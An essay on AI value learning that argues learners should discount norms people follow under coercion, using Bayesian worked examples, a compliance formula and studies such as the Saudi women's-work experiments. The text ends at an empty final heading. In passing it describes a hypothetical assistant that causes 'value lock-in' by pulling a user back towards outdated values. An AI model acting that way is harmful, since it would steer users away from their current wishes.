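# Discounting Coercion-Sustained Norms When AI Infers Values from Existing Practice

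## How AI systems infer values from what people do and write

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. A value learning system infers what people want from their behaviour, judgements or writing, rather than from a list written by a programmer. Researchers turned to this approach because people can't write a complete list of what they want. For example, a person who sends a household robot to fetch a cup also wants it not to knock over the lamp or wake the baby, but is unlikely to mention either.

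An AI system that infers human values gets most of its evidence from existing practice, meaning what people now do, enforce and write. This evidence is plentiful and covers matters no programmer would think of. However, people follow some norms (shared rules whose breach others disapprove of or punish) because they care about what the norms protect, and others to avoid the consequences of breaking them. A system that observes only behaviour can't distinguish the two. One proposed remedy is to discount norms that rest on coercion, i.e. to count them as weaker evidence of what people value. Whether the reasoning behind this remedy is sound and whether anyone could carry it out are open questions.

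### Prior and likelihood

The reasoning uses two ideas from probability. A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees a piece of evidence. A likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if a hypothesis were true.

Suppose a man sees his neighbour walking to work and wonders whether she enjoys walking. He knows nothing else about her, so his prior is 50 percent. He estimates that the chance of seeing her on foot on any given morning is 80 percent if she enjoys walking, and 20 percent if she doesn't, because she would then mostly take the bus. Seeing her walk is therefore four times as likely if she enjoys it as if she doesn't. This likelihood ratio of four turns his even odds into four to one, or an 80 percent probability that she enjoys walking.

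Then he reads that the bus drivers are on strike. He was right that she walked, but she had no bus to take and would have walked either way. The ratio therefore drops to one, and he is back at 50 percent.

### Reading values off the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that a machine could infer people's values from surroundings they have already arranged to suit themselves. Earlier methods inferred preferences by watching people act (usually called inverse reinforcement learning) or by asking them to rate and compare things. Shah and colleagues' robot instead gets one snapshot of a room and infers the preferences of the person who has been living in it, on the assumption that the room is "already optimized for what humans want".

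"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" gives the example of a robot that Alice tells to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to say that she doesn't want it broken. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time before the robot arrives, and the vase is intact. The robot considers the reward functions she might have had, each of which scores states of the world by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For each set of weights θ, it calculates p(s₀ | θ), the probability of the room being in its current state s₀, by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that could have led there. It then picks the weights that make s₀ most probable, after allowing for a prior. Relatively few ways of moving around the room leave the vase standing, so an intact vase is much more probable if Alice minded breaking it, and the robot walks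 around it. The robot learns almost nothing about her taste in carpets, because the room would look the same whatever she thought of them.

The method did well in a handful of gridworlds, simple environments laid out like a board game. In one, a robot with no instructions found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started, and it began picking apples. A robot using a rival method, which penalised every change to the room, smashed a toy train to keep it in one place.

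The method failed with a vase that stood well away from any route Alice would have taken. The robot gave broken vases a weight of about zero and walked through the vase. This is a bad result for the household, but the inference is correct, because an intact vase that Alice had no occasion to break is no evidence that she cared about vases. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it went back to avoiding the vase, since she might have started with the vase in her path.

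Alice is the only person in these gridworlds. Suppose we add a landlord who evicts any tenant who breaks a vase. Alice avoids the vase, it stays intact, and the robot infers the same penalty on broken vases as before. This inference is correct in a narrow sense, because Alice does want to avoid breaking vases while the landlord is around. But the robot would keep guarding the vase even after the landlord had sold the building and the threat of eviction was gone.

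Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they wrote the features by hand and gave the robot full knowledge of how its world worked. They also pointed out that a state can suit people without anyone having arranged it, as with the oxygen in the atmosphere. Their paper introduced the idea but is no longer state of the art. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and recovered skills for simulated robot bodies, in some cases from a single state, but acknowledged that such information could not fully replace direct supervision. More recent research on household tasks has mostly returned to observing people. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) use four considerations to explain how people arrange objects. One is where others would usually expect to find an object, which is a norm, though a harmless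 one. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a language model receives several examples of a user's past behaviour and picks, from a fixed list, the preference that should guide the current task.

### Text and ratings

Language models take in existing practice on a far larger scale, starting with pretraining, in which they learn to predict how passages of text continue. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that this stage accounts for the vast majority of the data a model sees, and that developers typically add the assistant's identity and values only afterwards, in post-training.

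Pretraining isn't designed to teach morals, but it's hard to predict how a quarrel or a court report continues without some picture of what people expect of each other. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched the internal activity of 14 models from four families for directions matching care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five categories of a theory in moral psychology. Models already had these directions after pretraining, in an arrangement that aligned with human judgements, and post-training changed that arrangement only selectively. A model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without favouring either, so this is evidence of how models represent morality but only weak evidence of which values they favour. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that rules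 nobody has put into words, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, affect behaviour because they are already embedded in the network that makes the predictions.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates a curated set of good answers. Annotators then see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call arguably the most common approach to alignment.

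Prior and likelihood turn up here as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the common form of this training, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as the updating of a prior. The ideal end result gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly the old model holds. The pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. (Strictly this is a prior over what to say, and only loosely one over what people value.)

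*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how much of the prior from pretraining survives training on human ratings. A reward model starts out as a language model, so the team compared reward models built on two families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one preferred "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The team then trained pairs of their own on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a model from a third family,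 Qwen, still differed after that many. These were small models scoring one-word answers, and the differences cover only a few dimensions of value. Still, human ratings are supposed to convey what people want, and here they only partly overrode the values the models had learned from text.

Other results make later training look more powerful. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied only post-training and tracked how it changed models' stances on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning changed them substantially, and early in training. For one small Llama model trained on real chat logs, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of the run. Ratings-based training on standard datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. So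 a developer can change the values a model learned from pretraining text if the new data express a clear stance. But the new data also come from existing practice, and they favor some values over others. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that post-training can amplify those leanings.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a proxy for them. It also describes researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with models acting as judges. A model judge learns what is normal largely from text, so this change presumably gives that text even more influence.

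### The argument for a discount

Inference from a room and training on ratings share an assumption from economics called revealed preference: what people choose shows what they prefer. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it through inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF alike. Both normally use a "noisily rational" version, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected value to the chooser. Tan and colleagues have several complaints about this. People make systematic mistakes, they build their preferences out of reasons, and behaviour alone can't rule out even the silly hypothesis that everyone is trying to get what they like least. The complaint about coercion is narrower. Someone could accept the whole model of choice and still make it, in five premises, the last of which doubles as the conclusion:

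1. Existing practice is evidence of what people value, because people could have acted otherwise.
2. Under heavy sanctions (costs that others impose for breaking a norm) people comply whatever they value.
3. Some norms persist mainly for that reason.
4. A learner can tell these norms apart from norms that people endorse.
5. So a learner should count them as weaker evidence of what people value.

The examples of the far-away vase and the bus strike both support premise 1. Premise 2 is a matter of degree, since even a raised eyebrow is a sanction, and we can calculate how quickly the evidence weakens as penalties grow.

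Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) offer some support for premise 3. In *Reading the Room*, they draw on earlier work to argue that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. In their own small example, communities of language models followed invented rules, such as writing "brimble" for "because", and withheld their answers from a newcomer that broke the rule. A newcomer that learned to write "brimble" did better on its questions, but this is no sign that it valued the word. Enforcement can therefore sustain a pointless rule, but it doesn't follow that enforcement sustains any particular rule people actually live under. Wynn and colleagues also think that arbitrary rules help keep the wider system of norms stable, so a rule with no merit of its own may still serve something people want.

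Some researchers also want AI agents to pay more attention to sanctions. This seems compatible with discounting norms sustained by coercion, because sanctions are good evidence of what a group enforces but poor evidence of what its members value. For example, an assistant working in an office needs to know the dress code whether or not anyone likes it.

Premise 4 looks like the weak one. The newcomers in *Reading the Room* copied the community's meaningless quirks along with its enforced rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks. Attending to sanctions reduced this copying somewhat, but explicit penalties for copying did not stop it. Telling enforced rules from mere habits should be easier than telling rules people endorse from rules they put up with. If nobody can make the harder distinction, a learner could still give all practice a little less weight, but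 that would weaken the evidence for keeping promises along with the evidence for flattering the boss.

There is some reason to distinguish fear from approval early. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, a personal assistant relying on an old picture of its user's values keeps pulling the user back towards it, a failure they call value lock-in. The model assumes this pull rather than deriving it from measurements of real users. But if real assistants have a similar effect, one that mistook fear for approval could help sustain a norm after the fear had lifted.

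### Discounting is not condemning

Under Premise 5, discounting a piece of evidence only removes the support it gave to a conclusion. When the man at the window hears about the strike, his confidence that his neighbour likes walking drops from 80 percent back to 50. For it to drop to 20, he would need evidence that is more probable if she dislikes walking, such as her grumbling about her feet.

When people are punished for breaking a norm, their compliance is weaker evidence that they value it. Suppose a learner has data showing that workers who skip the leader's birthday parade lose their jobs. It should then lower its confidence that the crowd loves him, but it shouldn't infer that the crowd hates him, since some of them may adore him. It should look for other evidence, such as what people say in private or who attends in a year when nobody takes names. Laws against murder also carry heavy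 sanctions, but a learner can discount people's obedience to them and still infer that people want such laws, because there is so much other evidence. A designer who marks a norm as bad because it was coerced adds a moral judgement that the inference didn't supply.

When a learner discounts a parade because people were pressured to attend, it falls back on its prior, which may be far from 50 percent. A language model's prior comes largely from text, and people may have written some of that text under the same pressure. If the learner discounts the parade but still counts the newspapers that praised it as reliable evidence, its estimate will stay about the same.

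## What it means for coercion to sustain a norm

A learner that discounts coerced norms needs a rule for identifying them. Whether a norm carries a sanction is too broad a test, because nearly every norm does, from the ban on murder to the custom of saying thank you.

Under some definitions, every norm would count as sustained by coercion. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, makes sanctions part of the meaning of "norm". It defines conventions as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because other people do, and if someone swapped all their memories of "hello" for "duck duck duck", they would say that instead. Sanctions are words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. When a way of sanctioning is itself a convention across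 a whole society, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm, because drivers copy each other and disapprove of anyone who drives on the wrong side.

Sanctions in this sense include praise as well as penalties, and they affect people who only hear about them. For example, an office worker who learns through gossip that a colleague was denied a promotion because of his beard may shave, even though nobody has mentioned his own. Under the paper's formal definition, which covers such cases, an agent is sensitive to a sanction if adding a record of disapproval to its memory makes the action less likely. This definition is useful for finding out what deters people, but it doesn't distinguish threats they welcome from threats they would rather be without.

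### Two tests

A working definition can combine two tests, both applied to the people a norm binds:

- **The compliance test:** would they stop following the norm if the sanction ended?
- **The ballot test:** would they vote, in secret, to keep the sanction?

A norm is coercion-sustained if the people it binds would stop following it and would not vote to keep the sanction.

Taxation shows why the compliance test isn't enough. If a country stopped penalising tax evasion, many people would pay less, so the compliance test alone would put taxation in the same class as extortion. But a taxpayer may want to keep her own money and still want the state to make everyone pay, herself included, because she wants roads and hospitals. Her payment is weak evidence of what she values, but a vote for enforcement would be strong evidence.

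The ballot test isn't enough on its own either. Suppose a devout village fines anyone who misses prayers. Most villagers would pray without the fines and find them insulting, so they would vote to abolish them. But it would be a mistake to call their praying coerced, because the fines aren't why they pray.

The table below applies both tests to some familiar norms. The answers are rough judgements, since nobody held these ballots.

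| Norm | Would people stop if the sanction ended? | Would they vote to keep the sanction? | Coercion-sustained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying tax | Many would | Probably | Probably not |
| Driving on the correct side | No, because they would crash | Probably | No |
| Keeping to speed limits | Many would | Probably | Probably not |
| Duelling | Probably | Uncertain | Perhaps |
| Foot-binding | Parents probably would | Depends on who votes | Probably, if girls vote |
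| Limits on women's work | Some would | Depends on who votes | In part |

Duelling looks like the clearest case of coercion, since a gentleman who refused a challenge risked being known as a coward. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, describe honour codes under which even the friends of a "coward" lose standing, so every breach tests everyone's loyalty. Presumably few men would have risked being shot if they could have refused without penalty. But their votes in the ballot are harder to predict, because a man could dread fighting a duel and still think the threat of one kept people polite.

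Foot-binding is difficult for a different reason. In China, families bound young girls' feet, largely to improve their chances of marriage. The sanction was other families' reluctance to accept a bride with natural feet, and most parents would probably have stopped if that reluctance had ended. But the girl herself never complied, since an adult bound her feet, and she was too young to vote on the sanction. Her mother could vote, but if she had already bound her daughter's feet, she might well want to keep the sanction, because abolishing it would remove the advantage the girl had suffered for. A vote among mothers and a vote among daughters could therefore have opposite results.

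### Who votes, and on what

The result of the ballot test depends on who counts as bound by the norm. A law against theft binds everyone, so everyone should vote on it. If only thieves voted, the law would look sustained by coercion. The rule that a slave must obey binds slaves and benefits their owners, so counting the owners' votes could make slavery look broadly supported. A reasonable principle is to include everyone who would face the sanction for breaking the norm, whether or not they want to break it, and to leave out people who only impose it.

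Even then the group may be divided. Suppose a dress code binds 100 people, of whom 60 would drop it if the sanction ended and 60 would vote to end the sanction. It may seem that the code coerces a majority. But the two sixties need not be the same people, and the overlap could be as small as 20:

- 40 would drop the code but vote to keep the sanction, like the taxpayer.
- 40 would follow the code anyway but vote to end the sanction, like the devout villagers.
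- 20 would drop the code and vote to end the sanction.

The overlap could also be as large as 60. Separate polls on the two tests can't show its actual size, so a learner would need both answers from each person. Recording the share of people whom a norm coerces would also be better than labeling the whole norm coerced or free, because a yes-or-no label would hide a minority who suffer badly under a rule that most of the group likes.

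The compliance test has its own ambiguity, because a sanction can end for one person or for everyone. If the tax office excused one man, he might stop paying and still use the roads that other people paid for. If it excused everyone, he might stop because his neighbours had. Habit also blurs the result, since people may follow a rule for months after everyone has stopped caring about it. People who wrongly expect punishment will also comply as if it were real. The test is therefore most useful when the sanction ends for everyone, everyone knows it has ended, and enough time passes for habits to fade.

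### Where a norm came from and who enforces it

Neither test concerns how a norm began. Suppose a conqueror forces a country to drive on the left. A century later, his police are gone and drivers keep left to avoid hitting each other, so it would be odd to call the norm coercion-sustained. Conversely, the founders of a club may freely agree on a dress code that later members dislike and follow only for fear of expulsion.

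A learner that uses present behaviour as evidence of present values should account for why people comply now. A norm's history is a useful clue, especially if the people who imposed it are still in charge. The history also matters because long coercion may have changed what people sincerely want, and the norm would then no longer count as coercion-sustained under either test.

Sanctions can come from the powerful or from peers. A state can fine or imprison people who break a rule, and neighbours can gossip about them or refuse marriages with their families. The definition covers both kinds of sanction, because either can make people comply with a norm they would rather not have.

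Saudi Arabia's limits on women's work have involved both legal and social coercion. Until 2011, the law required a male guardian's permission for a woman to take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports that many but not all hiring firms kept asking for permission after the law changed. The American Economic Association's *Gender roles and misperceptions* (2020) describes a similar gap between law and custom. Young women were eager to use new legal freedoms, such as driving, but still faced social pressure to conform. A learner that looked only at statutes would conclude too early that the coercion had ended.

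Sanctions by peers are also harder to end. A ruler can repeal a decree, but nobody can alone change a norm that everyone enforces on everyone else. This is one reason to imagine a secret ballot, where people vote on a change the group could make together. Their daily behaviour only shows what each person does while everyone else stays the same. Pressure from above can even lead peers to push in the opposite direction. In a mathematical model in *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, incentives to work for the collective good can lead group members to enforce norms that oppose it.

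### How an unwanted norm can last

Enforcement can sustain a norm even if most people would vote to end it, and even if the rule is pointless, as with "brimble" in *Reading the Room*. Boyd and Richerson (1992) gave the classic argument for this in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish provide a public good, which others can enjoy without taking on the burden of punishing. These free riders do better than the punishers, so punishment should die out. It can survive if people also punish those who fail to punish.

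In a hypothetical village, each villager spends one day a month painting stones, which lowers his well-being by 10 points. If he refuses, the others shun him and he loses 30 points. Shunning someone lowers a villager's own well-being by 2 points, but if he won't shun a refuser, the others shun him too and he loses 30. Each villager is therefore better off painting than refusing, and better off shunning refusers than staying friendly with them. These incentives don't depend on whether the painted stones benefit anyone. If the stones are useless, every villager loses 10 points a month and still has no reason to stop alone.

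Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, add that punishing is a small burden when defectors are rare. Once all the villagers paint their stones, there is nobody to shun. This is a problem for a learner that tries to detect coercion by counting punishments, because it may see very few where the threat works best.

The argument explains how an unwanted norm can last once everyone enforces it, but not how everyone came to enforce it. It also assumes that the villagers know what would happen to them if they refused. In practice, people have to guess this from what others say and do, and others may be pretending.

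### Pretending to agree

The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for cases where social pressure leads people to state preferences they don't hold. In the Soviet Union, one of his examples, Centola and colleagues summarise him as saying that people hid their opposition partly for fear that their neighbours would denounce them, and that those neighbours were feigning enthusiasm for the same reason.

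Kuran also used preference falsification to explain why such regimes can collapse quickly. When a few people say what they really think, others find it easier to do the same. Suppose ten citizens all oppose a regime but differ in how many others must speak out before they will. One needs no others, two need two, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first citizen speaks out but nobody follows, so public opposition stays at 10 percent. Now suppose one of the two citizens who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. He joins the first, their example brings in a third, and the process continues until all ten have spoken out. Public opposition has risen from 10 percent to 100 percent, although nobody's opinion of the regime has changed.

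Public opinion can therefore be a very poor guide to private opinion. Kuran's account easily explains why people would comply with a norm they dislike, but it is harder to explain why they would punish others for breaking it, as they do in the stone-painting village. Centola and colleagues suggest that people do this to look sincere. Others may suspect that someone who merely complies is faking, and criticising those who don't comply is an easy way to seem like a true believer. For example, a student who dislikes heavy drinking may mock a sober friend so that nobody doubts his own enthusiasm.

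They tested whether this motive could spread a norm that almost nobody wants, using a computer simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid. Each agent had eight neighbours. A few were true believers who always followed the norm and pressed others to follow it if enough of their neighbours were breaking it. The rest privately opposed it, with convictions of varying strength, *s*, spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on an agent was

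*p* = (neighbours enforcing the norm − neighbours enforcing defiance) / all neighbours.

An opponent followed the norm if *p* was greater than *s*. He also enforced it on others if *p* was greater than *s* + 0.125, where 0.125 represents the burden of enforcing.

Suppose an opponent has three true believers among his eight neighbours and nobody is pressing the other way. Then *p* is 3/8, or 0.375. He will enforce the norm if his conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of opponents. If he gives in, he adds to the pressure on his other neighbours, some of whom give in too. Before long, people who have never met a true believer are enforcing the norm on each other.

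Five true believers among 995 opponents could set off a cascade that ended with nearly everyone following and enforcing the norm if the five lived next to each other, but not if they were scattered at random. Adding an equal number of opponents who could never be swayed did not stop the cascade. When every agent could see the whole population rather than just its neighbours, a handful of believers was not enough, and it took about a third of the population to start a cascade. Links between distant parts of the grid also made cascades less likely.

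Centola and colleagues also let opponents convert, so that those who had been faking support eventually came to believe in the norm. Compliance then collapsed, because the norm had depended on enforcement by people who didn't believe in it. This is likely because true believers in the model enforce the norm only when they see people breaking it, whereas fakers enforce it whenever they feel enough pressure.

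The norm that prevails after a cascade is an extreme case of one sustained by coercion. Nearly everyone follows and enforces it, but if the pressure ended, its opponents would go back to breaking it. In a secret ballot, the population would presumably vote 995 to 5 against it.

The simulation doesn't show how often this happens. Centola and colleagues gave the believers much stronger convictions than the opponents, and they assumed rather than demonstrated that people enforce norms to seem sincere. They also acknowledge that it may be nearly impossible to find convincing evidence that a real norm's supporters are impostors, since social scientists may be no better than neighbours at telling believers from impostors.

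A simpler possibility is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Most people may privately reject a norm, wrongly assume that most others accept it, and expect a punishment that few would impose. Centola and colleagues consider this arrangement fragile because it depends on people not knowing what others think. If this explanation is right, telling people what others think should change how they behave.

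### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Each session had about 30 men, recruited from the same area so that many would know each other. On average, a man knew 15 of the other 29. Each man took an anonymous survey on his phone, which included the statement "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside the home." He then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. Overall, 87 percent agreed with the statement, and about three-quarters underestimated how many others did.

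A random half of the men then saw the true figures for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among those who saw no figures, 23 percent chose the service. Seeing the figures raised this by 9 percentage points. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, while the rest signed up at about the same rate whether or not they saw the figures.

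Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them. The wives of men who had seen the figures were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16 percent versus 6 percent) and to have interviewed for one (6 percent versus 1 percent). The study was too small to detect whether more of them were working outside the home. The results also rely on the husbands' reports, though the men had no obvious reason to invent an interview.

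The men may have hidden their real views even in an anonymous survey, so the researchers checked this in a separate national survey of about 1,500 married men in the same age group. Half stated their opinion directly, and 82 percent of these men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The other half took part in a list experiment, in which each man said only how many statements on a list he agreed with, not which ones. Only some lists included the statement about women working, and the difference in average count between the two kinds of list gave an estimate of 80 percent support. The two figures are close, which suggests that the men weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

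In the same national survey, only 4 percent of the men had a wife working outside the home. A learner that observed only where women worked could easily conclude that Saudi husbands almost unanimously opposed their wives working outside the home. The discount is meant to prevent this kind of error. But the experiment suggests that fear of other men's disapproval was only part of the explanation, since around two-thirds of the men who saw the true figures still took the gift card. Some may have doubted the figures, and others may have had wives who didn't want a job or already had one they could do from home.

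The survey also measures opinion on the norm only indirectly, because it asked the men whether women should be allowed to work, and a man could agree and still prefer that his own wife stay at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but it found markedly different patterns when it asked about the effect on the family. A person may support the freedom to work and still worry about the children, and a learner shouldn't assume that the first opinion cancels out the second.

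The norm also binds women, whose opinions the main experiment didn't measure. Bursztyn and colleagues studied women's choices in another experiment, with about 300 women who had expressed interest in a one-day job conducting phone surveys from home. A Saudi survey company offered them that job or a similar one outside the home, which paid 20 percent more and covered transport. Before they chose, the company told a random subset about the 82 percent result. This raised the share choosing the outside job from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up to do it from 15 to 26 percent.

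The information changed many women's choices, but two-thirds of those who received it still chose to work from home. They had signed up for a job at home, and some may have preferred it. Others may have had husbands among the 18 percent.

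## What obedience under threat reveals about values

In Saudi Arabia, researchers could compare what men did with what they said in an anonymous survey. A learner often has only the behaviour, and has to decide how much an act should change its estimate of someone's values when refusing would have brought a penalty. Ordinary inference discounts the act as evidence of values once the learner counts the penalty among the person's reasons for acting, so the learner doesn't need a special rule about coercion.

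### Compliance as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of evidence about what people want have the same structure. A person picks one option from a set, and the more she values an option, the more likely she is to pick it. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a robot shows her two routes and asks which is better. Often they are implicit. If she switches the robot off, she could instead have done nothing, so the robot can infer that she would rather have it stand still than carry on. Jeon and colleagues call this a reward-rational choice and give its probability as

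P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options,

where β measures how consistently she picks what she values most.

Compliance with a norm fits this structure. Suppose a worker can attend the leader's birthday parade or stay at home. Let *v* be the value he places on attending, compared with staying at home in peace. Let *s* be the sanction for staying at home, and *b* the consistency of his choices (the β above). Attending is then worth *v* to him and staying at home is worth −*s*. Putting these two values into the formula and simplifying gives

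P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*v* + *s*))).

When a worker is threatened with a penalty for skipping a parade, his liking for the parade and his fear of the penalty add together, so a large enough threat can outweigh any amount of dislike.

### One free act and twenty-four coerced ones

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *b* is 1 and the learner thinks the worker is equally likely to like the parade (*v* = +1) or to dislike it just as much (*v* = −1).

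With no sanction, he attends 73 percent of the time if he likes the parade and 27 percent of the time if he doesn't. Seeing him attend once therefore raises the probability that he likes it from 50 to 73 percent, a likelihood ratio of 2.72.

Suppose that he would lose his job if he stayed home, and that *s* is 4. He attends 99.3 percent of the time if he likes the parade and 95.3 percent if he doesn't. The ratio is only 1.04, so seeing him attend raises the learner's probability that he likes it from 50 to 51 percent. Because likelihood ratios multiply, about 24 coerced acts provide as much evidence as one free act.

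Refusing, unlike obeying, is stronger evidence of his values when he is threatened. Under the same threat, he stays at home 0.7 percent of the time if he likes the parade and 4.7 percent if he dislikes it. Staying at home is about 7.1 times as likely if he dislikes the parade, so seeing him do it lowers the probability that he likes it to 12 percent. Without the threat, the ratio would be only 2.72.

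| Sanction *s* | Ratio towards liking if he complies | Such acts needed to equal one free act | Ratio towards disliking if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.8 | 4.19 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.8 | 5.67 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 24 | 7.09 |
| 6 | 1.006 | 172 | 7.35 |

The discount grows gradually, so the learner doesn't need a threshold at which a norm counts as coerced. Compliance under a sanction of 1, which might represent some muttering from colleagues, keeps more than half its weight as evidence.

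Suppose 100 workers share the same values, and 95 attend the parade while 5 stay at home. A learner that ignores the sanction will infer with near certainty that they like the parade. If it can consider any value of *v*, it will estimate *v* as +3, the value that would produce 95 percent attendance with no sanction. But workers with *v* = −1 would produce the same attendance under a sanction of 4.

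A learner that knows about the sanction reaches the opposite conclusion from the same attendance figures. The 95 attendances favour liking by about 53 to 1, but the 5 absences favour disliking by about 18,000 to 1, so the overall odds are about 330 to 1 that the workers dislike the parade. All the evidence of dislike comes from the absences, because attendance always favours liking in this formula, however large the threat.

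Rare dissent deserves this much weight only if the learner can recognise it. Suppose one worker in twenty misses the parade through illness, whatever he thinks of it. If the learner can't tell illness from protest, the ratio for an absence falls from 7.1 to about 1.7. Real crowds also have mixed opinions, and the five who stay at home may be those who hate parades most, so their refusal is weaker evidence about everyone else's views than about their own.

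### Finding the size of the sanction

All of these results depend on knowing *s*, which the learner can't infer from behaviour alone. The formula contains only the sum of *v* and *s*, so 95 percent attendance fits workers who mildly dislike the parade under a sanction of 4, workers who mildly like it under a sanction of 2, and enthusiasts under no sanction. If the learner assumed a sanction of 2 in the example above, the evidence from the same 100 workers would favour liking over disliking by about 14 million to 1. Watching more workers under the same threat wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

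The learner therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a place or period without the sanction. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) illustrate this in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* with the same formula, which they use to describe how people judge each other. In their example, 73 percent of museum visitors donate when nobody is watching and 92 percent donate when a stern attendant stands by the jar. The logarithm of the odds of donating is about 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the attendant's influence is about 1.5.

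The same method would work for the parade if a neighbouring town held one without penalties and only 27 percent of its workers came. The log-odds would be −1 there and +3 in the first town, so the sanction would be the difference, 4. But this assumes that workers in the two towns feel the same about parades. If many people had moved to the second town to get away from parades, its low attendance would be a poor guide to opinion in the first town.

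Comparing periods is also difficult, because a sanction can outlast the law behind it, as it did in Saudi Arabia. The relevant *s* also includes penalties that people wrongly expect. The formula treats *v* as fixed, although years under a sanction may change what a person wants.

A learner that can't measure the sanction can still allow for one. If it thinks sanctions of 0 and 4 are equally likely, one act of compliance has a ratio of 1.41, compared with 2.72 for a free act and 1.04 for a coerced one. This is sensible, but it leaves the learner closer to its prior, which gives more influence to whoever chose that prior.

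### What no amount of behaviour can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a harder problem. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the behaviour and must infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

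They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if the learner may choose the planner freely. For instance, all of the following fit a woman who eats breakfast every day:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite, and always picks what she wants least.
- She wants nothing in particular, and eats breakfast mechanically.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these silly explanations. They are among the simplest available, because a realistic account of a person's biases takes much longer to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of her wants is about as simple as the same account with every want reversed.

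In the compliance formula, *b* corresponds to the planner. If we reverse the signs of *b*, *v* and *s* together, every probability stays the same. The worker who attends the parade under threat could therefore be a man who likes parades, wants to lose his job, and reliably picks what he likes least. Data from other towns can't rule this out, because both accounts predict the same attendance everywhere. This ambiguity is therefore worse than not knowing the sanction, a problem that a good comparison can solve.

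Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's wants or planning, which it can't get from observation. This needn't be a serious problem because, as they point out, people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that *b* is positive, i.e. that people generally pursue what they want.

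The division between *v* and *s* is more controversial. If a worker goes to the parade because he would hate to disappoint his friends, we could call that a sanction or something he values, and his attendance would be the same either way. Walker and colleagues mention psychologists who reject the distinction between a person's situation and his disposition for a similar reason, since we can redescribe pressure from an experimenter as a need to please the experimenter. A designer who wants to discount coerced norms has to decide where to draw this line and can't work that out from more data about behaviour.

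### Options the person never had

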